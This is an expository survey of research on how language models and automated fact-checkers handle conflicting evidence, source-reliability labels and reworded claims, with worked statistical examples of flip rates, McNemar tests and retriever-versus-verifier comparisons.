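Suppose a search about the Lindal bridge returns passage A, in which the bridge never closed, and passage B, in which the council shut it. Nothing in either passage shows which is right, so the verdict may depend on how closely each one matches the claim, how it is written, how often it appears or who published it. Only some of these are reasonable grounds for trusting a passage.

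### Two web pages with opposite answers

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied such conflicts with ConflictingQA, a set of contentious yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They used GPT-4 to write the questions, Google to find web pages for both answers, and two language models to label which answer each page supported. From each page, they kept the passage most similar to the question. They then gave an LLM one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded which passage its answer matched.

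A paragraph's win rate is

$$\text{WR}(p)=\frac{\text{answers that agree with }p}{\text{all comparisons of }p\text{ with opposing paragraphs}}$$

Each pair appears in both orders, because models often favour a particular position. A paragraph paired with five others therefore appears in ten comparisons, and if the model agrees with it in seven of them, its win rate is 0.7.

The models were GPT-4, Claude Instant v1, Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5 and WizardLM v1.2, all from 2023. These are the properties that Wan and colleagues compared with the win rates:

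| Property of the paragraph | Correlation with win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Similarity to the question, measured with embeddings | strong for every model except GPT-4 |
| Longest word sequence shared with the question | positive but weaker |
| Positive or negative tone; how predictable the text is to a language model | small, varying by model |
| Readability; number of different words | none |

The result in the first row isn't necessarily a fault, since a paragraph about artificial sweeteners in general should lose to one about aspartame when the question is about aspartame. To test whether relevance cues could raise the win rate without better evidence, the researchers had Claude Instant edit the "yes" paragraphs. Some edits added keywords from the question or an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question. Others added scientific references, made the tone more objective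 or used more technical language. As a control, the researchers appended "Thanks for reading!"

The relevance edits raised win rates substantially compared with the control, while the style edits had no effect or lowered them. The announcement is the best evidence of a shortcut because it adds no information about the answer. Another relevance edit, a sentence that makes the paragraph's position obvious, is weaker evidence because it changes what the paragraph asserts.

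The style results are harder to interpret, because an LLM that rewrites a paragraph in technical language may also change its content. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports this problem with scientific claims restyled by an LLM. The LLM sometimes changed "30%" to "roughly 30%", which makes a claim harder to refute, and human annotators often disagreed about whether a rewrite had kept the meaning.

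Another limitation is that the model had to choose one of two paragraphs, whereas a fact-checker can answer NEI (not enough information). When the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one paragraph covered Old World species and the other described American ones, so both could be accurate.

Asking the models what convinced them could not replace these tests. When Wan and colleagues had models rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the win rates. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found much the same in a newer model. He asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most influenced its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to find which actually had. The model's choice matched the removal result on 26% of 200 questions. With nine documents, the average per question, random guessing would match about 11% of the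 time.

### Retrieved passages and invented ones

ConflictingQA measures which of two opposing paragraphs a model sides with. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović et al., 2024) instead measures how far a single passage moves a model's verdict. It uses 5,490 claim-passage pairs from DRUID, the web dataset on which re-rankers often followed BM25.

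Their measure starts with the probabilities that a model gives to "true", "false" and "none" without the passage (P₀) and with it (P₁). For each verdict t, it scales the change by the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\Delta(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P_1(t)-P_0(t)}{1-P_0(t)} & \text{if } P_1(t)\ge P_0(t)\\[2ex]\dfrac{P_1(t)-P_0(t)}{P_0(t)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score, called accumulated context usage (ACU), is the average of the three values after reversing the sign for the two verdicts that the passage doesn't point to. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a refuting passage moves "true" from 0.5 to 0.2, "none" from 0.2 to 0.1 and "false" from 0.3 to 0.7. The three changes are −0.60, −0.50 and +0.57, so

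$$\text{ACU}=\frac{0.60+0.50+0.57}{3}=0.56$$

A negative score means that the passage pushed the model away from the verdict it supports.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on DRUID and on two datasets of synthetic passages, CounterFact and ConflictQA. On the synthetic datasets, supporting passages had much more influence than refuting passages, which often had negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were rare and supporting passages had less influence.

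How the synthetic passages were made probably explains much of this. CounterFact fills templates with facts such as a person's citizenship. Its evidence either repeats a false claim word for word or restores the true fact, so it is short, overlaps heavily with the claim and contains almost no hedging. An earlier Llama model wrote ConflictQA's claims, and ChatGPT wrote some of its evidence. By contrast, about half of the passages that automatic search found for DRUID had no clear position or weren't enough to settle the claim.

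Synthetic sets also contain more conflicts between a passage and the model's stored knowledge. In CounterFact, 97% of supporting passages conflicted with the verdict Llama gave without evidence, compared with 58% in DRUID. Hagström and colleagues call such conflicts rare in retrieved text, which is hard to reconcile with DRUID's 58%.

On DRUID, the best predictors of whether a model used a passage related to the passage's origin. Both models were more likely to follow a refuting passage if it came from a fact-checking site. Passages published after the claim, and the original fact-checker's summary, probably benefited in the same way. The researchers suggest that fact-checking articles discuss the claim directly and in assertive language. The articles may also contain the verdict, as the leaked snippets in MultiFC did. A model that follows an explicit refutation isn't making a mistake. Llama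 made less use of long refuting passages, and references to outside sources made little difference.

Overlap between claim and evidence was the best predictor of use for ConflictQA's supporting passages, but it correlated only weakly with use on DRUID. The weak correlation is compatible with the results of the ConflictingQA edits, because it doesn't rule out that adding the claim's words to a passage would increase its influence. Cohere's re-ranker had selected DRUID's passages, so most of them probably matched their claims fairly well, and real passages differ in many ways at once.

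### Repetition and the record of a source

Real searches often return several versions of the same text. Naphade extended ConflictingQA's design to groups of documents, with 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, and gave four models evidence against their initial answers. Paraphrases of one document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, while distinct documents changed 63% to 68%. But when an answer changed, it took fewer distinct documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2).

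In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) compared the effects of repetition and source type. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one fact about a fictional person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Using tables kept the style constant. The models tended to favour government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social-media users.

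Showing the social-media table twice under the same username reversed the preference for the government source in all 13 models, even though it added no new source. When two users shared a single table, the government source kept its advantage. The repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of users sharing it. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found that simple prompts were insufficient and that preferences for particular sources sometimes completely overrode the content.

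A source's type is only a rough guide to its reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu instead told models how often each source's earlier reports had proved correct. They swapped the track records of two sources that disagreed, keeping the rest of the scenario the same. The table shows how much this swap and two other changes shifted the models' choices, in percentage points.

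| Model | Identified the better record | Exchanging the records | Independence of the evidence | Order of presentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

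All six models could identify the source with the better record, but the effect on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. When a trusted record settled the question, they were right 97% to 100% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish them. Order had little effect on most of these models, but it shifted choices by about 40 points in two others, Qwen3.5-27B and InternVL3.5-14B.

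Zhang and colleagues don't mark any choice as correct in the unresolved cases. In those cases, it is sensible to side with whichever position has the better record, and this is quite different from being swayed by an announcement at the top of a page.

### Swapping reliability labels in a fact-checker

Some fact-checking systems attach a reliability label to each source. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, designed a controlled test of how these labels affect a verifier. They start from a rule, which they call a contract, that the content of the evidence should decide the verdict and the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it searches for more evidence.

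The test, TrustSwap, has four steps:

1. The model receives a claim and several passages, each with its source's web domain and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN.
2. It returns a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a request for more searching if it needs one. The request is recorded only, with no second search.
3. The researchers change every HIGH label to LOW and every LOW label to HIGH. All texts, source names and other labels stay the same.
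4. They run the model again and compare the verdict, the confidence and the search request separately.

The model always generates its most probable next word, so chance doesn't affect the comparison. Of the 1,584 claims, 984 come from AVeriTeC, 200 from SciFact and 400 from CONFACT. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) introduced CONFACT, a dataset of claims with conflicting sources. Most source labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, and from a manual list of about 150 domains.

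Su and colleagues count only confident pairs, in which the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. The flip rate is the share of these pairs in which the verdict changed:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{reversals}+\text{abstention flips}}{\text{confident pairs}}$$

A reversal is a change from "supports" to "refutes" or back. An abstention flip is a change to or from NEI. If 100 confident pairs include two reversals and seven abstention flips, the flip rate is 9%.

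One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. When the source label for ice.gov went from HIGH to LOW, a 4-billion-parameter model changed its verdict from "supports" to "not enough information" (NEI), lowered its confidence and requested more searching. Of these changes, only the new verdict violated the contract.

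The main setting uses the AVeriTeC claims and a neutral prompt, which explains the labels but doesn't advise the model on how to use them. "RL" below means reinforcement learning, in which the researchers trained the model by rewarding correct verdicts and citations. Veri-R1 is a 3-billion-parameter fact-checker that other researchers had already trained in a similar way.

| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Abstention flips |
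| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Across all three datasets and both prompts, the Qwen3 models had flip rates between 3.8% and 22.6%, while Veri-R1's lowest was 15.8% and its highest 50.0%. Veri-R1 had to use an unfamiliar answer format, so its figures may not reflect its normal performance.

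Confidence and search requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. In the main setting, when the swap lowered the labels, the 4B model's confidence after RL fell by 7.3 points on average, and its rate of requesting more searches rose by 6.7 points. The models evidently used the labels as signs of reliability and broke the contract only in the verdict. A test that recorded only the verdict would have missed this difference, and would make a model that ignored the labels completely look ideal.

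### Instructions and training on swapped labels

Su and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the model that the label was not a sign of truth and should not change the verdict. The flip rate rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the RL-trained 4B model, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0% on AVeriTeC.

But the prompt also advised the model to request more searching, rather than give a verdict, when all its evidence came from low-trust sources. A model that followed this advice would change its answer to NEI when the source labels were lowered, and abstention flips made up 18.6 of the 20.0 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show the effect of the rule alone. Reversals fell in all six comparisons for the 8B models, with and without RL, but rose in all three for Veri-R1.

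Instructions can change how much source information influences a model. When Zhang and colleagues added a principle for weighing evidence to an organised record of that evidence, two 27B Qwen models became 39 and 47 points more responsive to the sources' records. But that instruction strengthened a cue, while Su and colleagues wanted to remove a cue's effect on one output and keep it on two others.

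The researchers trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each claim and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The flip rate changed little at 4B parameters but rose at 8B in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, even though the rewards did not involve the labels.

The training data may have contributed. It had only 311 claims, and every claim with a LOW source was false, so the model could have learned to treat LOW as a cue for "refutes". A model that had learned only this cue should have made more reversals, but the 8B model made fewer on AVeriTeC, and its abstention flips doubled. It also gave NEI for 26% of the original claims, up from 16%, so a general shift towards abstaining may explain part of the increase in abstention flips.

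To break the link between labels and verdicts, Su and colleagues trained on each claim twice, once with its original labels and once with them swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. This way, LOW appears with supported claims as well as refuted ones. VitaminC's contrasting passages apply the same remedy to text. For the 4B model, the flip rate fell from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main setting and also fell clearly in three of the other five, while accuracy held steady throughout. The labels still affected confidence and search requests.

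The improvement carried over to a label change the model had not trained on. When the researchers replaced every label with UNKNOWN, the flip rate was 6.5%, compared with 7.9% after ordinary RL. For a milder change, from HIGH to MEDIUM and MEDIUM to LOW, the improvement was 0.6 points, which was uncertain.

Even at 4B, the method reduced only abstention flips, while reversals stayed at 1.9%. After ordinary RL, the verdicts on 29 claims flipped in at least four of five training runs. These verdicts still flipped after training on swapped labels, 23 of them in every run.

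At 8B, the flip rate went from 15.0% to 14.7%, well within the variation between runs, and reversals rose slightly. The swapped examples may have had little effect because the model was trained on them too little, rather than because of its size. It trained for the same 25 steps but with a learning rate four times smaller, because the original rate made training unstable.

### Whether a label should ever change the verdict

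Su and colleagues give two reasons for the strict contract. First, the system adds the labels, so they may be wrong, outdated or under an attacker's control. Second, the model can already express doubt through its confidence and search request, so keeping the verdict fixed loses no information. The second reason holds only if users see those outputs, because a user shown only "supports" can't tell that the verdict depends on one dubious website.

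There is also a more basic objection, which applies when sources conflict. Suppose one source supports a claim and is right with probability r, while another refutes it and is right with probability s. If the sources are independent and the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, then

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s)+(1-r)s}$$

If the supporting source has reliability r = 0.9 and the refuting source has reliability s = 0.6, the claim is true with probability 0.86. Swapping the two reliabilities lowers this to 0.14, which changes the better verdict from "supports" to "refutes" although neither text has changed. If both sources support the claim, the probability is 0.93 either way. If there is only one source and it supports the claim, lowering its reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 still leaves the claim more likely true than false. So, provided that even LOW sources are right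 more often than not, a change of label can justify reversing the verdict when the evidence conflicts, but not when it is unanimous.

The strict contract makes no such distinction, but *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* gives a practical reason to make one. It found that information about sources' credibility improved LLMs' fact-checking on conflicting evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that such information must never affect a verdict.

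The distinction also weakens one of Su and colleagues' arguments. For the 4B model after RL, 74% of reversals occurred on claims with at least one HIGH source and no LOW one. They argue that weighing sources by reliability can't explain these reversals, because the swap lowers all the HIGH sources together. But such claims can also have MEDIUM sources, whose labels stay the same. If passage B came from a HIGH source and passage A from a MEDIUM one, the swap would make A's source the more reliable one, and a model that weighed sources by reliability would change its verdict from "supports" to "refutes".

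A flip can correct an error. One claim was that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Raising a Facebook source's label from LOW to HIGH changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", which was the gold label. The flip rate measures how much verdicts depend on source labels, whether or not that dependence makes them worse.

Reliability labels are judgements about institutions, and Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Private interests can capture governments, and members of a marginalised group may know more about their own situation than an official body does. If labels determine a system's verdicts, the system will repeat the errors of whoever assigned them.

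Su and colleagues accept that other contracts are defensible and offer a weaker one, under which a model may abstain because of a label and only reversals count as errors. They suggest it for systems that pass unresolved claims to human fact-checkers. They recommend the strict version for systems that publish verdicts directly or whose labels outsiders could manipulate. Under the weaker contract, someone who could mark reliable sources as LOW might prevent a verdict on any claim that depended on them.

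The choice of contract can change which model looks better. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B did worse under the strict contract, with its flip rate in the main setting rising from 10.5% to 15.0%, but better under the weaker one, since reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

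## Testing whether wording steers a fact-checker

Su and colleagues swapped source labels but left the passages unchanged, so their edits couldn't change what any text meant. A test of wording has to edit the text, and any edit may alter the meaning. It also has to include the search, because rewording a claim can change which passages the verifier receives. Most of the benchmarks described so far test one component, often with the gold evidence supplied. Testing a complete fact-checker requires several versions of each claim, with a known relation between them.

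### Contrast sets, counterfactual data and CheckList

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed building "contrast sets" by making small changes to a test example, usually so that its correct label changes. In one of theirs, the claim is that school uniforms should be worn, and the passage is an objection that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to remove. If "worn" is changed to "banned", the passage supports the claim instead of opposing it.

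Formally, a contrast set for an example x is a sample from

$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\epsilon\}$$

where y′ is the correct label of the edited example x′ and d measures how far the edit has moved it. Gardner and colleagues leave d to expert judgement. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every member right, which is much harder than scoring well on average. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of four versions right, independently of the others, would be consistent on only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the sets. On ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on contrast sets than on the original tests.

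Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, since edits chosen because one model gets them wrong mostly reveal that model's quirks. They also point out that a contrast set can show that a model fails but not that it is sound, because nobody can write every nearby example.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits for training in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked people to rewrite a text so that a different label became correct, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For natural language inference, three other people checked each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. A model trained to label SNLI hypotheses without their premises was right 69% of the time. When trained on the original and edited examples together, such a model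 did little better than guessing.

A tester can adopt their instructions and the rule that nobody approves their own edits. However, editors given the same film review often changed different parts of it (the positions of their edits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.26), so a text seldom has a single smallest edit.

CheckList, introduced by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond Accuracy*, is a method for testing a language system from its inputs and outputs alone. It has three types of test:

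- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction.

Invariance tests can detect verdicts that change when they shouldn't, and directional tests can detect verdicts that fail to reverse when they should. Neither needs a gold label for the original text, because the tester compares two outputs.

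Both faults appeared in a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, which was 91.3% accurate on ordinary test data. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same thing, but the model labelled 98.6% of such pairs as different. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" mean different things, but it labelled every such pair as duplicates.

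### From diagnostics to a procedure

None of these three methods separates a search from the judgement that follows it. To test a complete fact-checker, their parts can be combined as follows:

1. Choose claims with known verdicts and evidence in the collection that the system searches.
2. Reword each claim without changing its meaning, so that it shares more or fewer words with its evidence.
3. Make a small edit to each wording that reverses the correct verdict.
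4. Have other people confirm both kinds of edit.
5. Arrange the versions so that high and low overlap occur equally often with each verdict.
6. Run every version, and run the original claim again unchanged.
7. Run the system with the new wording sent only to the retriever, then only to the verifier.

No study found from 2025 or 2026 carries out all of these steps on a fact-checker, so the design is assembled from published parts.

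Writing the claims would not take long. Crossing two wordings with two verdicts gives four versions of each claim, and three of them have to be written. Workers for Kaushik and colleagues took about four minutes to edit a sentence, so writing 600 new versions for 200 claims would take about 40 hours. Gardner and colleagues similarly report that roughly 1,000 contrast examples took about a person-week for many of their datasets.

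### Crossing overlap with the correct verdict

Suppose the evidence is "The Lindal bridge is older than the cemetery." Here are four versions of a claim about it, with their Jaccard overlaps:

| Correct verdict | High overlap | Low overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| supports | The Lindal bridge is older than the cemetery. (1.00) | The Lindal crossing predates the graveyard. (0.14) |
| refutes | The cemetery is older than the Lindal bridge. (1.00) | The graveyard predates the Lindal crossing. (0.14) |

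Each column uses the same words for both verdicts, so neither overlap nor any single word helps identify the right one. A verifier that answers "supports" when the overlap is above 0.5 and "refutes" otherwise gets two of the four right. It changes its verdict after both harmless rewordings and misses both reversals. If a benchmark contained only the top-left and bottom-right versions, the same verifier would score 100%.

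The results should include the scores for all four cells. A single difference between cells can improve because a model gets worse at the easy cases, a weakness it shares with the HEUR score.

Bandel and colleagues applied part of this design in ALSQA, whose reworded questions include some that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer. Workers rewording those questions had to preserve the reason there was no answer. One unanswerable question, "What vehicle category did Chrysler change to in 1977?", shares many words with its paragraph about shrinking American cars. A fact-checking test can include "not enough information" (NEI) claims in the same way, provided that people confirm the evidence is insufficient.

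Bandel and colleagues ignored proper names when measuring overlap. A fact-checking test should also keep names, dates and numbers the same in both wordings. Otherwise it would partly measure whether the retriever can match different names for the same thing.

Hagström and colleagues' D measure can identify in advance the claims that another passage matches better than the gold one does.

### Confirming what the edits mean

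A checker might object that a crossing could be a ferry, or that a graveyard, unlike a cemetery, is next to a church. These objections matter because a system that responds to a real difference in meaning isn't making a mistake.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a suitable way to check that paraphrased questions keep their meaning. At least three people compared each of 500 paraphrases with its original. A paraphrase was accepted only if most of them agreed that it didn't add, remove or change an important entity, relation or condition, or change the point of the question. Annotators for *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* settled doubtful claims by asking whether any evidence could support one version but not the other.

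In that study, an LLM rewrote scientific claims under instructions to keep the facts unchanged. Annotators judged that 81.8% of the rewrites preserved the original meaning. The figure was 90.0% when the LLM only inserted a decorative word such as "notably", and 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers. In one rewrite, the claim that a model "excelled in Writing" became the stronger claim that it reached peak performance on writing tasks. The verifier accepted the original in nine of ten runs and rejected the rewrite in all ten.

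If 18% of the rewordings in a test of 200 claims changed the meaning, 36 claims would be affected, and a system with no fault could have a flip rate of 12% or more. Removing doubtful pairs before the test is therefore essential, although individual annotators in the study reported a change of meaning in 4.7% to 32.7% of their cases.

Software can help sort the candidates. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, rewrite claims from conversations and accept a rewrite only if it scores high enough on

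$$s=0.4\,e+0.2\,\text{sim}+0.4\,(1-c)$$

An NLI model compares the rewrite with the original claim and its conversation in both directions. The lower of the two entailment probabilities is e, and the higher of the two contradiction probabilities is c. Sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the rewrite and the original claim. With e = 0.90, sim = 0.80 and c = 0.05, the score is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.38 = 0.90, which is above the verification threshold of 0.70.

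A wording test shouldn't rely on this score alone. NLI and embedding models can themselves give higher scores to sentences that share words, so the filter may reject good rewordings that have few words in common with the original, which are the most useful ones for the test.

Edits meant to reverse a verdict also need checking, because the new claim may not contradict the evidence. *NumPert* (2025) changes numbers to test models that judge claims from given evidence. Numbers are easy to change without affecting the rest of the sentence, but a passage reporting that a bridge closed in 2019 doesn't rule out another closure in 2021. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) has an LLM replace selected facts in an answer with plausible but wrong ones, producing four versions with more and more errors. A similar series could show how large an error has to be before a fact-checker detects it.

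### Repeated runs on the same claim

Many LLM systems choose their words partly at random, so the same claim can receive different verdicts on different runs. To measure this, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) runs each input three times and reports the share of claims for which all three verdicts agree. A wording test needs a similar baseline, because some verdicts would change even without rewording.

Taking the majority of several runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* runs each version of a claim ten times. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering "supports" in each run, and five or more such answers out of ten count as an overall "supports". The probability of falling short is 0.166. The chance that two sets of ten runs on the unchanged claim would disagree is therefore

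$$2\times0.166\times0.834\approx0.28$$

If the chance were 90% per run, the two sets would almost never disagree. So random flips come mainly from claims on which the model is undecided, and harmless rewordings are also most likely to change the verdicts on these claims. The study's flip rates range from 2.4% to 16.8%, but without flip rates for repeated runs on the original claims, we can't tell how many flips the wording caused.

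Majority voting also changes what the test measures. Someone who enters a claim once gets the verdict from a single run, so a test of what users experience should compare single runs.

### Separating the retriever from the verifier

Let c be the original claim and c′ the reworded one. R(c) is the set of passages found with the original wording, and V(c, R(c)) is the verdict on the original claim given those passages. Comparing this verdict with those of four further runs shows where the wording has its effect:

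- V(c, R(c)) again, to measure noise
- V(c′, R(c)), with the new wording sent only to the verifier
- V(c, R(c′)), with the new wording sent only to the retriever
- V(c′, R(c′)), with the new wording sent to both

The system should search again in the repeated run, because the search results may also vary. A re-ranker that reads the claim should receive the same wording as the retriever, unless the tester wants to examine the re-ranker separately. Some systems, such as Liu and colleagues' SUCEA, already search with a rewritten claim but give their verdict on the original.

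A closed commercial system may accept only one text, which limits the tester to the first and last comparisons. If the system lists its sources, the tester can still compare the lists to see whether the new wording changed the search.

### A worked test with 200 claims

Suppose a test of 200 claims gives these invented results, counting a flip whenever a verdict differs from that of the first run:

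| Retriever receives | Verifier receives | Flips | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | original, repeated | 4 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| original | new wording | 9 | 4.5% | 2.4% to 8.3% |
| new wording | original | 17 | 8.5% | 5.4% to 13.2% |
| new wording | new wording | 24 | 12.0% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p̂ among n claims, it runs between

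$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 flips, the centre is 0.127 and the distance to each end is 0.045. The Wilson interval works better for small counts than the simpler method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. With no flips at all, the simpler method would give an interval of exactly zero, whereas Wilson's would still extend to 1.9%.

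These intervals don't show whether rewording caused more flips than repetition, because both rows involve the same 200 claims. If the first run happened to give an unusual verdict, both later runs are likely to differ from it. A paired test accounts for this by using only the claims that flipped in exactly one of the two comparisons.

Suppose two claims flipped in both the repeated run and the fully reworded run. This leaves 22 that flipped only after rewording and 2 that flipped only on repetition. If rewording made no difference, each of these 24 claims would be equally likely to fall in either group. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

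$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{24}{0}+\binom{24}{1}+\binom{24}{2}}{2^{24}}=2\times\frac{1+24+276}{16{,}777{,}216}\approx0.00004$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The p-value stays below 0.0002 however many claims flipped both times, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption that two did.

When only the retriever receives the new wording, p is between 0.0002 and 0.007, so this effect is also clear. When only the verifier receives it, p is between 0.06 and 0.27, so the data neither establish nor rule out an effect on the verifier. The difference between 17 and 9 flips is also uncertain. If three claims flipped in both of those runs, p would be 0.12, so it is too early to conclude that the retriever is more sensitive than the verifier.

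Testing several rewordings of each claim requires another method, such as a paired bootstrap, because versions of the same claim aren't independent observations. The bootstrap draws 200 claims at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the results for each claim together, and recalculates the difference in flip rates. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference depends on the choice of claims. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* uses 1,000 such resamples and corrects for the large number of comparisons.

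### Why the parts need not add up

The retriever and verifier runs have 26 flips in total, and the fully reworded run has 24. Each count includes noise, so the total counts it twice. Subtracting the four repetition flips once gives 22, which is lower than the 24 observed.

Even without noise, the verdict flips from changing the wording for each component separately needn't add up to the total in the full run. A claim whose verdict flips when either component alone receives the new wording counts twice in the sum but only once in the full run. Another claim's verdict may flip only when both components receive the new wording.

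The effects can also cancel out. Suppose the original claim about the Lindal bridge retrieves a passage that uses the words "bridge" and "closed", and the verdict is "supports". The new wording, with "crossing" and "shut", retrieves passage B instead. In the retriever-only run, the verifier still receives the original claim, so it may fail to connect "bridge" with "crossing" and answer NEI. In the full run, it receives the new wording and may answer "supports" again. The verdict then flips only in the retriever-only run, because that run pairs the original claim with a passage retrieved by the new wording, which users would never encounter. The separate runs can suggest where a problem lies, but only the full run measures how large it is for users.

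### Reporting missed reversals

A system can have a low flip rate because it makes little use of the evidence. The study of rewritten scientific claims includes a clear example. It pairs each claim with one table or figure that supports it and another that refutes it, and the last column shows how often each model gave the correct verdict on both.

| Model | Flip rate after rewriting | Both verdicts correct, original wording |
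| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-2B | 4.7% to 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.9% to 10.7% | 61.7% |

The small InternVL3 model answered "supports" in 84% of runs with supporting evidence and in 81% of runs with refuting evidence. Rewording rarely changed its verdict because it usually answered "supports" whatever the evidence, so its slightly better flip rate is misleading.

Here the researchers edited the evidence. Researchers can't do that when they test a complete system that searches the web, so they have to reverse the claim instead. When the system misses the reversal, the results should distinguish answering "supports" to both versions, which is contradictory, from answering NEI to both, which may only mean that the system didn't find the evidence.

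A flip can also correct an error. One claim in the study stated, in awkward English, that there were more bacterial categories "in clinical samples than cultures by media". The evidence supported the claim, but Qwen3-VL-8B rejected it in all ten runs. After an LLM rewrote the sentence more clearly, the model accepted it in nine. Flip rates should therefore be reported with accuracy before and after the edit.

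### A published test of each component

Park and Zubiaga's experiment is the closest to the component tests. They used DialFact, a set of claims from conversations, where a speaker may say "he" because the name came up earlier. They replaced such pronouns with the names, then measured the effect on retrieval, on verification with gold evidence and on the complete system. Their filter, described above, used the rewritten claim only when it seemed faithful to the conversation.

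| Test | Original claim | Pronouns replaced | Replaced if accepted by the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval: gold evidence in the top result | 53.5% | 55.5% | 55.6% |
| Verification with gold evidence: macro-F1 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Complete system: macro-F1 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 23.2 |

Replacing pronouns improved retrieval and verification when each was tested alone, but made the complete system worse. Most of the loss came from refuted claims, whose F1 fell from 16.0 to 9.6.

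The result has several limitations. The complete system was a poor fact-checker, with only one retrieved passage and about 35% accuracy. The retrieval figures cover only factual claims, while the other two rows cover the full test set. Replacing "he" with a name can also change more than the wording, because the software may choose the wrong person. Park and Zubiaga report that Chamoun and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier study of DialFact (2023), where replacing pronouns raised document recall from 56.9% to 67.0% but lowered verification accuracy from 44.1% to 42.7%.

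Safer edits, which expanded contractions, restored punctuation and corrected capital letters, changed macro-F1 by less than 0.3 points, both with gold evidence and in the complete system. But these figures don't show how many verdicts changed, because gains and losses can cancel out in an F1 score. Park and Zubiaga also didn't test how the verdict changes when only the retriever receives the new wording.

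### Rewording studies in search and question answering

More evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an LLM answers questions using retrieved documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compares answers to paraphrased questions twice, once with the documents held fixed and once with a new search for each paraphrase. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with an LLM judging whether the answers agreed:

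| Dataset | Overlap of retrieved documents | Agreement, documents fixed | Agreement, new search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 76.4% | 65.5% |
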